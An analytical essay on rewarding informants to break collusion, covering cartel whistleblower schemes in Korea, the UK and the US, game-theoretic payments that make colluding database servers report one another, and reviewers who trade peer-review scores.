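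| Time of payment | Part after the firms first pay the fine, the rest after any appeals | End of the investigation | Once the case has produced a fine |

The KFTC has paid informants since 2005, but usually in small amounts. By 2024 it had paid about 13.4 billion won for 178 cartel reports, according to Chambers, an average of 75 million won (about $55,000). Its largest award, 1,755,970,000 won, went to a person who reported seven steelmakers for fixing the price they paid for scrap (Joo, *Whistleblower in 'Steel Mill Scrap Collusion' to Receive 1.75 Billion KRW*, 2021). Competition Policy International's *South Korea offers high rewards to steelmakers price fixing whistleblowers* gives a total of 1.89 billion won for 20 informants in the first half of 2021, so the other 19 shared about 134 million won, an average of 7 million each.

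The old Korean rules paid between 1 and 20 percent, and the rate fell as the fine rose. Informants found it hard to work out what they would get, according to Asia Economy, and critics thought the cap too low for people who risked their jobs. In February 2026 President Lee Jae Myung called for "a reward that will change their life and fate", and four months later the KFTC removed the cap. It gave the example of a flour cartel fined 671 billion won, where an informant with the best evidence could have received 10 percent, or 67.1 billion won (about $50 million), as Asia Economy's *Cap on Rewards for Reporting Collusion Abolished* reports. An informant who took part in the cartel or cooperates badly can lose up to 30 percent of the reward. In November 2026 the KFTC fined 15 financial companies a record 1.62 trillion won, 10 percent of which would be 162 billion won, for colluding in auctions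 of government bonds, according to The Korea Times' *FTC to fine 15 firms $1.2 bil. for rigging gov't bond bids* (2026).

The CMA explained in *Blowing the whistle on cartels* that it raised its maximum reward in June 2023 because secrecy makes cartels hard to find and households were struggling with the cost of living. The reward is small compared with Korea's. The CMA once fined two makers of furniture parts £2.8 million after a tip from an informant, and today's maximum would be 9 percent of even that modest fine. The CMA bases the reward on how useful the information was, how much harm it helped to stop, and how much effort and risk the informant took on, rather than on a percentage. It does not promise a reward in advance or negotiate. Someone who took part in the cartel can get immunity but normally no money, unless their role was minor, such as that of an employee occasionally sent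 to a cartel meeting by their superiors.

The American programme started in July 2025, and officials also gave secrecy as the reason for it. It made its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026 (Justice Department, *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*). In that case, employees of an online used-car auction had rigged bids with people at another company from November 2020 to February 2022. EBLOCK, which bought the auction business in 2020 and did not immediately stop the bid rigging, agreed to pay a fine of $3.28 million, of which the informant received about 30 percent. The programme covers only crimes that affect the Postal Service, but this restriction is weak, since mailing some documents was enough in this case. According to King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), written by a former official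 who helped to launch the programme, awards in large cases could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What an employee has to lose

A firm that reports its cartel gives up its share of the future profit. An employee usually has no such share, but risks losing a salary, a career in the industry and the goodwill of colleagues. These losses do not depend on how many firms divide the profit.

The Korean steel case gives an idea of the difference. The seven firms colluded for eight years, and the KFTC fined them 300.083 billion won, according to Kwon's *7 Steel Companies Colluding on Scrap Metal Prices Caught*. Suppose the cartel saved them the same amount, spread evenly across the firms and the eight years. Each firm would then have saved about 5.4 billion won a year. At a δ of 0.95 per year, the savings from all later years would be worth about 102 billion won to a firm, 58 times the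 informant's reward.

Now suppose the informant was an employee who earned 100 million won a year and had 20 years left to work. At the same δ, never working again would cost the employee about 1.22 billion won, less than the reward of 1.76 billion. Moving to a job at 70 percent of the old pay would cost only 0.37 billion. The reward, though too small to matter to a firm, was therefore enough for an ordinary employee. It was not enough for an executive earning 500 million won a year, who would lose 6.1 billion by never working again.

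This assumes that the informant was sure of being paid. Someone who saw only a one-in-five chance of getting the reward would have valued it at 0.35 billion won, slightly less than the cost of moving to the worse-paid job. Under the new Korean rule, the reward in the same case could be as high as 30 billion won, which would cover the loss of a whole career even if the informant put the chance of payment at one in 24.

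Doubling the number of firms from seven to 14, with the same total savings, would halve each firm's stake but leave the employee's unchanged. The chance that some employee reports the cartel rises with the number of people who know about it, for example if each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting in any year.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year | Average time until the first report |
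|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.5 years |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| 200 | 87% | 1.2 years |

Two firms with 100 informed employees each are thus much easier to expose than ten firms with five each. Larger cartels often have more people who know, but only because each new member brings in its own staff. The number who know also matters if a firm tries to buy their silence, since it must pay each of them, as in the model of Aubert and colleagues.

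Reprisals add to what an employee can lose by reporting. To help governments design a reporting scheme for AI companies, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, collected histories of 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from two public lists of well-known cases. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The ranges reflect missing information. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, although it helped 17 to 30 percent. Because famous cases rarely involve anonymous informants, these figures probably overstate the danger to someone whose name stays secret.

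Authorities can reduce what informants risk as well as raise the reward. The CMA normally uses a report only as intelligence, so that the employer never learns who supplied it. In the United States, a 2019 law forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report cartels, but it does not protect those who planned or initiated the crime. An employee who took part may also fear prison, which makes immunity valuable. King & Spalding notes that one person can receive both a reward and immunity from prosecution, although an individual qualifies for formal leniency only if the Antitrust Division did not already know about the cartel.

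### Whether money brings reports

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample acted partly for moral reasons, while money played some part for 27 percent. These figures are weak evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, and the sample contains only people who came forward and succeeded. The sample is more informative about what holds people back. At least 43 percent had feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent had doubted that anybody would act on their report. An informant with such doubts will discount any promised reward, so raising the reward percentage may achieve less than a record of following up tips.

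Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing but found conflicting results on whether money weakens moral motives. In a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits entitled them to 15 to 25 percent of whatever the government recovered, their leading motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them reported stress-related health problems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research on American rewards in financial regulation and related areas, which suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of good tips.

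The evidence on cartels is more limited. An Antitrust Division official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the American programme's first eight months, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). But we cannot infer from a rise in reports whether fewer cartels form or how long they last, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Nathan Miller addressed this problem in a 2009 study of American leniency for firms. He found that cartel discoveries rose just after the government made leniency more generous in 1993 and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The reward programmes are too new, or have paid too little, for a similar test. Until June 2026 a Korean informant could earn at most 3 billion won, even for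 reporting a cartel fined hundreds of billions.

### False reports

The most common objection to rewards is that people will invent cartels to collect them. All three schemes pay only for information that proves useful, so a liar would have to deceive the investigators to collect. The CMA insists on learning an informant's identity before it relies on them, and asks about their motives, partly to protect businesses from unfounded accusations. In the United States, knowingly lying to federal investigators is a crime.

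Beri and Baker argue that the number of bad tips matters less than the chance that one succeeds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in financial cases, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. The figures don't show how many tips were lies, but tips that lead to no award waste officials' time more than they harm innocent firms. Punishing innocent firms does more damage because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. If a guilty firm has a 30 percent chance of a fine of 500 and an innocent firm has no chance, breaking the law adds 150 to a firm's expected fines. If the innocent firm has a 10 percent chance of the same fine, breaking the law adds only 100.

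Courts sometimes overturn fines after the authority has already paid the informant. The KFTC has returned nearly 290 billion won to companies since 2022 because it lost in court, according to Lee (2026), in *FTC's costly crackdown on conglomerates generates little return*, though not all of these cases involved cartels. The KFTC used to pay the whole reward within three months of its decision. Since June 2026 it has paid a basic amount first and the balance once the fine is final.

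Paying late protects public money but makes the reward less attractive. At a δ of 0.95 per year, money that arrives after five years of appeals is worth 77 percent of its face value, and an informant who has lost a job may need it sooner. The Justice Department (2026) took the opposite approach in October with a separate programme for fraud, which pays an award up front for tips that lead to criminal charges.

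### Waiting for the fine to grow

When the reward is a percentage of the fine, and the fine grows as the cartel continues, an informant might profit by waiting. Suppose that the cartel has lasted t years, that the fine rises in proportion to its length, and that the informant gets nothing if somebody else reports first, which happens with probability p each year. With a δ of 0.95, waiting one more year pays only if

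0.95 × (1 − p) × (t + 1)/t > 1.

If nobody else knows, the informant should wait until the cartel is 19 years old. If ten other people know, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting in a year, the best time to report is after about six years. With fifty others, the best time is after little more than a year. When more people know, each of them therefore reports sooner, and it is also more likely that someone reports at all.

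The three schemes discourage informants from waiting in different ways. In Korea, only the first person with essential evidence could claim a reward under the rules that Chambers describes. The CMA gives less weight to old information, and its fixed maximum reward gives informants little reason to wait for the fine to grow. In the United States, an employee loses the chance of a reward on receiving a personal subpoena, and probably also once the employer has applied for leniency. But several American informants can share up to 30 percent of a fine, so someone who reports second may still earn something. Sharing the reward gives the Antitrust Division more witnesses but weakens the incentive to report first.

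At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Few of them could have expected a reward, so this shows that people do not usually delay reporting when they expect none, but not whether a percentage reward would tempt them to wait.

### Reporting to the employer first

Companies worry that employees who can earn a reward for reporting to the government will stop raising problems internally. The American rules try to prevent this. An employee who tells the company first, and then reports to the Antitrust Division within 120 days, gets credit from the date of the internal report. King & Spalding warn companies that an internal complaint therefore sets a deadline. The company has about four months to investigate and decide whether to apply for leniency, and its employee has a strong reason to go to the government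 before that period ends.

In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one outside it. Many people try the employer first, even though it may retaliate, and go elsewhere when that fails. It remains uncertain whether rewards reduce internal reporting, because so few of these whistleblowers could have claimed one. In cartel cases, losing some internal reports might do little harm anyway. Managers who hear about a cartel from an employee can apply for leniency, but those who helped run it can also use the warning to destroy the evidence.

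## Database servers paid to report one another

An employee who reports a cartel can hand over emails or describe a meeting. Computers that pool what they know about their users may leave no such evidence, so an outsider who wants to pay for reports must first find something a colluder can prove. Gong and colleagues found a way to do this for databases with identical copies on many servers. In their scheme, the reward needed to break collusion falls as the number of servers grows, even though the servers don't divide a profit.

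### Splitting a query

Private information retrieval lets a user look up a record in a database without revealing which one. Someone who checks an address on a blockchain, for example, may not want others to know whose payments interest them. The user could download the whole database, and *List-Decodable Byzantine Robust PIR* (2025) explains that no other method needs less communication when there is a single server and privacy must be perfect. A user can also hide the query from a single server by encrypting it, but schemes with several servers are much faster, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

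Suppose two servers each hold the same eight records, and the user wants record 5. The user tosses a coin for each record to decide whether it goes on a list, and gets 2, 5 and 7. The first server receives this list. The second receives the same list with record 5 removed. If record 5 had not been on the list, the user would have added it instead. Each server combines the records on its list, using an operation in which a record combined twice cancels out, and returns the result. When the user combines the two results, records 2 and 7 cancel and record 5 remains. Either list alone is the outcome of eight coin tosses and doesn't show which record the user wanted, but anybody who sees both lists can tell that it was record 5.

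In the general version, ℓ servers hold copies of the database, and the user splits each query among k of them, picked at random. The user's privacy then depends on those k servers not comparing what they received. Applebaum and Shechter (2026), in *Retrieve-Compute PIR and Its Applications*, call this assumption "difficult to justify in practice", and Ishai, Kelkar and colleagues (2024) list enforcing it as one of the obstacles to using such schemes. The servers can compare queries over an encrypted or anonymous channel, even long after the query, without the user seeing it.

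Gong and colleagues therefore assume only that, after successful collusion, at least one server knows something about the query that it could not have worked out alone. In their scheme, the outsider pays for proof of that knowledge and doesn't try to detect the conversation.

### A game with a hidden bit

A guessing game illustrates the idea. A host tosses a fair coin to choose 0 or 1, locks in the choice, and divides it among k players so that they can recover it only by combining all k parts. Anyone may then guess publicly. The first player to guess correctly wins $2, and each of the other players loses $4. A player who guesses wrong loses $4.

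A player who guesses blindly expects to lose a dollar, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. If the players pool their parts, they all know the answer and race to announce it. With equally fast connections, each expects

2/k − 4(k−1)/k,

which is −1 for two players, −2 for three and −2.80 for five. A player with a faster connection might still profit from pooling, but needs everybody's part, including that of the slowest player, who expects to lose. The payments therefore don't have to make collusion unprofitable for every player. One refusal is enough.

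### The payments and the proof

Unlike the hidden bit, a real secret is worth something to whoever learns it. Gong and colleagues call this value V and assume that every server that learns the secret gets the full V, no matter how many others learn it. Their model also includes four payments.

| Payment | Who pays or receives it |
|---|---|
| Fee, s | The user pays it to each of the k servers, and a server convicted of colluding forfeits it |
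| Reward, R | The first server to report collusion with correct evidence receives it |
| Penalty, P | Each of the other servers involved pays it |
| Fine for a false report, F | A server whose report turns out to be wrong pays it |

A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, holds the money. Before they start, servers deposit more than P and F. A commitment is a code that fixes a message without revealing it. The user posts a commitment to each part of the query, and the servers post commitments to their answers. A server that reports collusion submits its own part, the information it learned, and the calculation that produces that information from the parts. The accused servers must then open their commitments so that the contract can repeat the calculation. An accused server that doesn't respond is treated as guilty after several weeks, which gives a server that has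 gone offline time to respond.

Opening the commitments would publish the secret. That does not matter if every server cares only about money, because then nobody colludes or reports. But a malicious server might accept a loss to expose a user. For this case, Gong and colleagues let the accused disprove a report with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) study more generally when colluders can produce cryptographic proof against one another.

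### Why false reports don't pay

A competition authority can question an informant, but the contract can only check whether a claim about the query is correct. A server could therefore accuse servers that never colluded, either by guessing or by using information it already has about the user. A guess about a single yes-or-no fact is right half the time, and a server with information about the user's habits could be right every time.

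To prevent this, the user sends a decoy query along with the real one, in random order. A server that knows the real query can't tell it from the decoy. If it picks the real one, its report succeeds. If it picks the decoy, it is guessing and succeeds half the time. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a fine F and a reward R, a false report loses money on average if F/4 > 3R/4, so the fine must be more than three times the reward. With ω decoys, the fine must exceed (ω+2)/ω times the reward, which is twice the reward for two decoys and 1.2 times for ten.

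Deterring guesses requires much larger fines when servers can report less specific information. In a database of 1,000 records, a guess that the user did not look up record 17 is almost certain to be true. With one decoy, the fine would have to be about 2,000 times the reward to deter such guesses. The designer must therefore set a minimum amount of information that counts as evidence, and colluders who learn less than that go unpunished.

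Users can cheat as well. A user obviously knows the secret and could tell it to one server, which would report the others and share the reward. The two of them would pay k fees, get one back and collect R. They lose money if

(k−1)s > R.

With two servers, the fee must be larger than the reward, so users pay for the deterrent even when the servers are honest.

### One query, solved backwards

Gong and colleagues divide collusion over a single query into three steps. The servers first decide whether to collude, then each hands over either its true part of the query or a false one, and finally each decides whether to report. In this version, the reward for reporting is zero.

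Suppose that two servers have handed over their true parts, so both know the secret. If the other one is about to report, a server that stays silent will certainly pay the penalty, while one that also reports has an even chance of being first. Both therefore report, and each expects V − P/2 from having been truthful. A server that handed over a false part would still have its fee. With k servers, each loses the race with probability (k−1)/k, so truthful collusion does not pay when

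s + P(k−1)/k > V.

If V is 100 and the fee is 1, the penalty must exceed 198 for two servers, about 124 for five and 110 for ten. The user's secret is safe in both remaining equilibria, where the servers either don't collude or pretend to collude by giving one another false data.

The result needs two small corrections. With no reward, a server that is certain its partner will stay silent gains nothing by reporting, so silent collusion is also an equilibrium. A reward of one cent removes this equilibrium. The formula also leaves out the fee that the winner of the race keeps. A later paper by Gong, Kate and colleagues, *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, includes this fee. For two servers and no reward, the condition becomes (s + P)/2 > V, which raises the smallest penalty from 198 to 199.

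By backward induction, the same payments work for any known number of queries. The one-cent reward matters here too, because without it the last query would have two equilibria, one better for the servers than the other. The servers could then sustain collusion on earlier queries by threatening to play the worse equilibrium on the last one, as Benoit and Krishna showed for games with more than one equilibrium.

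### When nobody knows the last query

If no server knows which query is its last, collusion can survive under private punishment, in which a server never again colludes with any server that has reported it. We can find the reward that breaks this collusion by considering a server that has always colluded without reporting and is now deciding whether to report once.

The report betrays the k−1 other servers that received parts of the same query. It costs the reporter something later only if a user happens to pick one of them again together with the reporter. Let q be the probability that a later query brings the reporter together with none of the servers it betrayed. With k = 2, it betrayed one of the ℓ−1 others, and each of these is equally likely to be its next partner, so q = (ℓ−2)/(ℓ−1). With larger k, q is the fraction of all possible sets of k−1 partners that contain nobody it betrayed:

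q = [(ℓ−k)(ℓ−k−1)…(ℓ−2k+2)] / [(ℓ−1)(ℓ−2)…(ℓ−k+1)].

When three of the 101 servers are chosen, the reporter has 4,950 possible pairs of partners. Of these, 4,753 include neither of the servers it reported, so q is 0.96.

On each later query, the reporter misses out on V with probability 1−q. Discounting and adding up these losses gives the stake, which the reward must exceed:

R > δ/(1−δ) × (1−q) × V.

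This is the threshold in Gong and colleagues' main theorem. Their proof considers a server that reports every time it can. Such a server gets V + R whenever all its partners are new to it, which on its i-th later query happens with probability at least qⁱ. Reporting every time is better than permanent silence if

R + (V + R) × qδ/(1−qδ) > V × δ/(1−δ),

and this simplifies to the same threshold. With k = 2 the reason is easy to see, because each report closes off one more partner and so costs the same as the one before.

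The servers now know that collusion will lead to a race for the reward. For truthful collusion to be unprofitable, the theorem also requires

s + P > (R + P)/k + V.

With the winner's fee included, this becomes (s + P)(k−1)/k − R/k > V. A group that colludes and lets one member report each time loses money exactly when this condition holds. Chen and Rey worried about price-fixing cartels whose members take turns reporting like this.

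### Why more servers need a smaller reward

The table gives the reward threshold for V = 100 and δ = 0.99.

| Servers with a copy (ℓ) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 990 | 3,740 | 9,193 |
| 101 | 99 | 394 | 1,513 |
| 1,000 | 9.91 | 39.6 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 0.9901 | 3.96 | 15.8 |

For k = 2 the threshold is 9,900/(ℓ−1). Gong and colleagues give a sample solution for 10,000 servers with a reward of 0.99, which is rounded and falls just short of the threshold. With their fee of 1 and penalty of 200, a reward of 0.995 would be enough.

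In the price-fixing cartel with n firms, the threshold falls because each new firm takes a share of a fixed profit. Here, a server that colludes earns 100 per query whether 11 servers hold copies or 10,000. The threshold falls because a reporter will hardly ever be paired again with the server it reported, and all its other partners will still collude with it. The threshold would be 9,900 if a user always queried the same two servers, which would make q zero, or if every server refused to collude with a reporter.

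Splitting each query among more servers raises the threshold roughly in proportion to (k−1)². A reporter betrays k−1 servers, and each of its k−1 partners on the next query has a chance of about (k−1)/ℓ of being a server it betrayed. Raising k from 2 to 5 therefore multiplies the threshold by about 16.

### What the user pays

The user's fees limit how large the reward can be. Gong and colleagues call a fee practical if the k fees together cost less than the secret is worth, so each fee s must be below V/k. Since (k−1)s must exceed R, the reward must be below V(k−1)/k. For two servers and V = 100, that limit is 50. The threshold of 9,900/(ℓ−1) drops below 50 only when ℓ is at least 200. By the same calculation, ℓ must be about 600 for a service that splits queries among three servers and about 2,000 for one that uses five.

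With 10,000 servers, the fees come to about 2 per query when k = 2 and about 20 when k = 5. The penalty falls from about 200 to 125 because each colluder is more likely to lose the race. A designer who wants low fees should therefore choose k = 2, while one whose servers can't afford large deposits might prefer k = 5.

The blockchain also charges for its work. Gong and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, posting a request would cost the user $0.74 and each answer would cost a server $0.18. If V is measured in dollars, these charges are similar to the fees for two servers. The blockchain charges don't depend on V, but all the other amounts scale with it, so protecting a secret worth $10 needs a tenth of the reward and penalty needed for one worth $100.

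### How often a server gets a query

The theorem discounts a payoff from a server's own next query by δ, however long the server has to wait for it, because the proof skips queries that go to other servers. If δ instead applies to every query that any user sends, the threshold is k/ℓ times as large. Gong and colleagues don't include this factor, but it follows from their model. A server receives a part of only k out of every ℓ queries, so a past reporter loses an average of (k/ℓ)(1−q)V per later query instead of (1−q)V. For k = 2, the threshold then falls from 990 to 180 with 11 servers, from 99 to 1.96 with 101, and from 0.99 to 0.0002 with 10,000.

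Which version applies depends on how busy the service is. Suppose users send 5,000 queries a day to 10,000 servers, with two servers per query, so that each server gets one query a day. An operator with a δ of 0.95 per year has a δ of about 0.99986 per day. The threshold is then about 71, more than 70 times the sample reward and higher than practical fees allow. With 100,000 servers and the same traffic, each server would get a query only every ten days. The threshold would fall a hundredfold, to 0.71, because each server would collude a tenth as often and would be a tenth as likely to be paired with a particular partner when it did.

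The figure of 200 servers therefore holds only for operators who value their next query at 99 percent of the current one. The number of servers needed rises with how busy the service is.

### The same servers every time

Some systems can't pick new servers for each task. In verifiable secret sharing, a dealer divides a secret, such as the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, among n parties, who can check that their shares are valid. Any k of them can together rebuild the secret. Gong, Kate and colleagues study dealers who use the same n parties repeatedly. Their threshold for the case where the end is unknown does not include n.

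Their formula makes reporting better than silence only if the reward exceeds the penalty by more than the fee. But their condition for making collusion unprofitable in the first place requires the reward to exceed the penalty by less than the fee, so no payments can satisfy both. The conflict arises because they assume that a reporter wins the race at most half the time, whereas a party that reports while everyone else stays silent is certain to win. With that corrected, and if a report ends all later collusion for the reporter, the reward only has to exceed Vδ/(1−δ), which is 9,900 for V = 100 and δ = 0.99, whatever the size of the group. But the fees that stop a dealer from framing the parties would also have to exceed 9,900 in total, for a secret worth 100. The only way to avoid these fees is for the parties to create the shares jointly, so that the dealer does not know who holds what.

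Fixed groups also make it harder to tell who colluded. In the database scheme, a secret can only come from the k servers that received parts of it. But if any k of n parties can rebuild a secret, a report proves that some group colluded, not which one. The simplest rule rewards the first reporter and penalises everyone else, so k−1 malicious parties and one greedy one could get n−k innocent parties penalised.

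Gong and colleagues avoid this by limiting which groups can rebuild the secret. In one of their examples, seven parties form seven groups of three, and any two parties share exactly one group. If parties 4 and 5 report, the third colluder must be party 1, because only the group of 1, 4 and 5 contains them both. The contract rewards the two reporters and penalises party 1, so a party that expects to be the slowest of its three to report refuses to collude. No innocent party loses money. However, all three members of a group must care about money, because two can be rewarded for reporting and only the third faces a penalty.

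### Coalitions that never report

All these results assume that colluders would betray one another for money, but servers with the same owner would not. Gong and colleagues use the term "strong coalition" for a group whose members trust one another completely. Rewards for reporting have no effect inside such a group, so the user's only protection is the chance that the query goes to enough servers outside it.

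The deterrent needs two independent servers, each facing the risk that the other will report first. Gong and colleagues therefore treat a secret as lost whenever at least k−1 of its k parts go to the coalition. The table applies their formula to a service with 10,000 servers.

| Servers in the coalition | Share of queries lost, k = 2 | Share of queries lost, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 percent | 1 in 21 million |
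| 1,000 | 19 percent | 1 in 2,200 |

The figures for k = 2 are pessimistic because they count every query that reaches even one coalition member. A coalition of 100 receives both parts of only about one query in 10,000. Still, splitting queries among five servers protects users from coalitions far better than splitting them between two, although it requires a reward 16 times as large.

The same formula applies to malicious servers, which ignore money. Gong and colleagues suggest allowing a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. With k = 2, one malicious server among 10,000 is enough to exceed this limit, because it receives a part of one query in 5,000. With k = 5, the service could tolerate eight malicious servers.

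Whether a coalition would stay small depends on how the value of a secret changes as more people learn it. If every member gets the full V, each new member makes the coalition likelier to learn a secret without reducing what the others get, so the coalition gains by admitting every server. Growth can stop only if secrets lose value as more people learn them, as with news that will move a share price. Suppose that a secret has a fixed total value, which the members split. With k = 2, two servers gain nothing by admitting a third, but with k = 3 and 10,000 servers, a coalition gains from every new member until it has 7,499. If the total value is also inversely proportional to the number of members, the coalition stops growing at 121.

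Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, confirms that payments for reporting can limit coalitions only when the secret is exclusive. This is a problem for the database scheme, because its theorem assumes that every server gets the full V. That assumption is cautious for setting the reward, but under it nothing keeps a coalition from growing. Colluders who trust one another less could instead sign a contract that fines whoever reports.

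### Servers that leave

A server that plans to leave knows which query will be its last, so a small reward should be enough to make it report. But penalties do little to deter it, since the contract can take no more than its deposit, and it might sell every secret it can before it leaves.

Gong and colleagues propose holding back all fees for a set protection period and using them as insurance. In their example, 1,000 servers answer 5,000 queries during this period, with two servers per query, so a departing server takes part in ten. If it colludes on all ten, its partners win about half of the races to report, and it owes five penalties of 200 each. Its deposit covers one, which leaves 800 unpaid. The ten queries brought in 20 fees, so each fee would have to be at least 40 to cover the gap. Gong and colleagues reduce this to about 5.4 by letting penalties shrink as a query gets older and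 by letting the fees earn interest. With 10,000 servers, a departing server would take part in only one query on average, and its deposit would be enough.

Departures, otherwise a problem, become useful when a service replaces all its servers on a fixed date. Gong and colleagues suggest this for services too small to pick partners at random. For example, two companies might run a database for a year and then hand it over to two others. Since both companies know the last day, backward induction applies, and the reward can fall from 9,900 to almost nothing if the penalty is large enough.

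The handover must end the two companies' dealings with each other, though. If they expect to return later, or run another database together, they still have future collusion to lose by reporting. They must also reason backwards from the end, which laboratory players learned to do only slowly. A service that relies on a known end should therefore offer more than a token reward at first, until the companies have learned to expect each other to report.

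The old servers also keep their parts of past queries and could compare them after the handover. Once a server has its deposit back, it can sell what it knows without penalty, so the contract should return the deposit only when the protection period for the server's last query is over. Gong and colleagues suggest asking for a proof of secure erasure before returning the money, which would show that the server has wiped its memory.

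## Strangers who trade peer-review scores, and groups that remember defectors

When users pick database servers at random, a server that reports another will rarely meet it again, so the reporting server has little to lose. People who cheat a stranger online are usually in the same position. Yet strangers do make corrupt bargains with one another, and some apparently keep them.

One such bargain occurs in academic reviewing, where large computer science conferences ask authors to review one another's papers. The NeurIPS conference received more than 21,000 submissions in its latest round, so a program assigns the reviewers. It uses "bids", in which reviewers say which papers they would like to read, and a measure of how well each reviewer's own work matches a paper. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers look for partners. Partners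 bid on each other's papers and give them high scores if assigned to them. This harms the conference and the authors whose papers it would otherwise have accepted.

### Why the deal fails in a single round

A deal has four steps. Someone posts an offer, the two partners exchange their papers' ID numbers, each bids on the other's paper, and each writes a review. Suppose that a favourable review is worth 100 to an author, and that writing one that will survive the other reviewers' scrutiny takes effort equivalent to a loss of 25. There is also a 2 percent chance of a penalty of 500, an expected loss of 10. If the program has assigned each partner to the other's paper, their payoffs are as follows.

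| | Partner inflates the score | Partner reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer inflates the score** | 65, 65 | −35, 100 |
| **Reviewer reviews honestly** | 100, −35 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A reviewer saves 35 by being honest, whatever the partner does, because the partner's review is a separate decision about a separate paper. Raising the value of a favourable review from 100 to 10,000 would make the deal more attractive, but each reviewer would still save 35 by breaking it.

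The rest follows by backward induction. Reviewers who expect an honest review in return gain nothing by using a bid on their partner's paper. If nobody will bid, telling a stranger which paper is yours only gives them evidence to send to the organisers, so there is no reason to post an offer either. Xing and Brian prove that the only subgame perfect equilibrium has no posts, no exchanges and no inflated reviews. But people do post offers, so something must deter reviewers from breaking deals.

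### Deadlines that recur

Major conferences have deadlines two or three months apart, and authors see the reviews of their own papers. The online groups also last from one deadline to the next, so members can name anyone who took a favour without returning it. Xing and Brian model a pair of reviewers who trade favours at every deadline and use grim trigger. Let b be the value of a favourable review, e the effort of writing one, and c the cost of spending a bid. Let d be the chance of being caught for one inflated review, F the penalty, and ρ the chance that a bid wins the partner's paper. The pair can keep the deal going if

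δ ≥ (dF + e)/b + c/(ρb).

The right side is the cost of keeping the bargain divided by the benefit it brings. δ combines the reviewers' patience with the chance that they will deal again. Suppose a bid costs 2 and succeeds 67.3 percent of the time, the success rate of the most sophisticated colluders in Xing and Brian's simulation. The critical δ is then 0.38, well below the 0.85 they assume.

The same inequality gives the detection rate that ends the deal:

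d > (δb − e − c/ρ)/F.

With these numbers and a δ of 0.85, that is about 11 percent per inflated review. If a conference doubles its detection rate from 2 to 4 percent, collusion becomes less profitable, but patient partners will continue.

Both thresholds depend on the effort of writing a convincing review, which language models have reduced. The last column of the table comes from Xing and Brian's simulation of 20,000 reviewers who differ in patience and in how much they value a good review. The other figures follow from the two formulas.

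| Who writes the favourable review | Effort | Critical δ | Detection rate that ends the deal | Simulated reviewers who can sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, by hand | 40 | 0.53 | 8% | 68% |
| The reviewer, with a language model | 8 | 0.21 | 15% | 92% |
| The authors of the paper | 0 | 0.13 | 16% | 95% |

The order of the three rows is more reliable than the percentages. When Xing and Brian varied the spread in how much simulated reviewers valued a good review, the share for handwritten reviews ranged from 52 to 87 percent.

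### The risk of being reported

Strangers can't exchange their papers' numbers at the same instant, so one of them has to go first. The other may be a genuine partner or someone collecting evidence. If q is the chance that the stranger is genuine, W the value of a lasting partnership and L the loss from being reported, going first pays when

qW > (1−q)L, or q > L/(W + L).

In the example, a partnership yields a net gain of about 41.7 per deadline, so W is about 278 at a δ of 0.85. If a reviewer loses 300 by being reported, they should go first only when at least 52 percent sure of the stranger. This threshold falls to 26 percent at a δ of 0.95 and rises to 78 percent at 0.5. Xing and Brian's settings give 57 percent.

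The stranger who receives the number compares W with what a report would bring, so a conference that wanted genuine colluders to report one another would have to offer a reward worth more than 278, or nearly three favourable reviews. But a much smaller reward might be enough to stop the deals, because it would attract people who answer the posts only to collect it. Once about half of the replies came from such people, nobody would dare to go first. An established cartel does not have this weakness, since its members already know one another. Xing and Brian mention that a conference could set such traps itself but advise against deceiving its own volunteers. With a reward on offer, reporters could also lure reviewers into deals they would not otherwise have made.

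### Bad luck or betrayal

Bids are secret, so if your partner does not get your paper, you can't tell whether they bid and lost or never bid. Like the syrup cartel, the pair must decide how to punish when the evidence is noisy. Xing and Brian consider a rule that ends the deal if the partner does not get the paper at k deadlines in a row.

The rule must be strict enough to deter partners from stopping their bids, since a partner who stops still receives favours for k rounds. This requires δᵏ to be at least the critical δ, so with δ at 0.85 and a critical value of 0.38, k can be at most 5.96. The rule must also be lenient enough to spare loyal partners who are unlucky. If bids succeed 67.3 percent of the time, k must be at least 2.06 to keep the chance that a loyal partner misses k times in a row below 10 percent. A rule of three, four or five misses meets both conditions.

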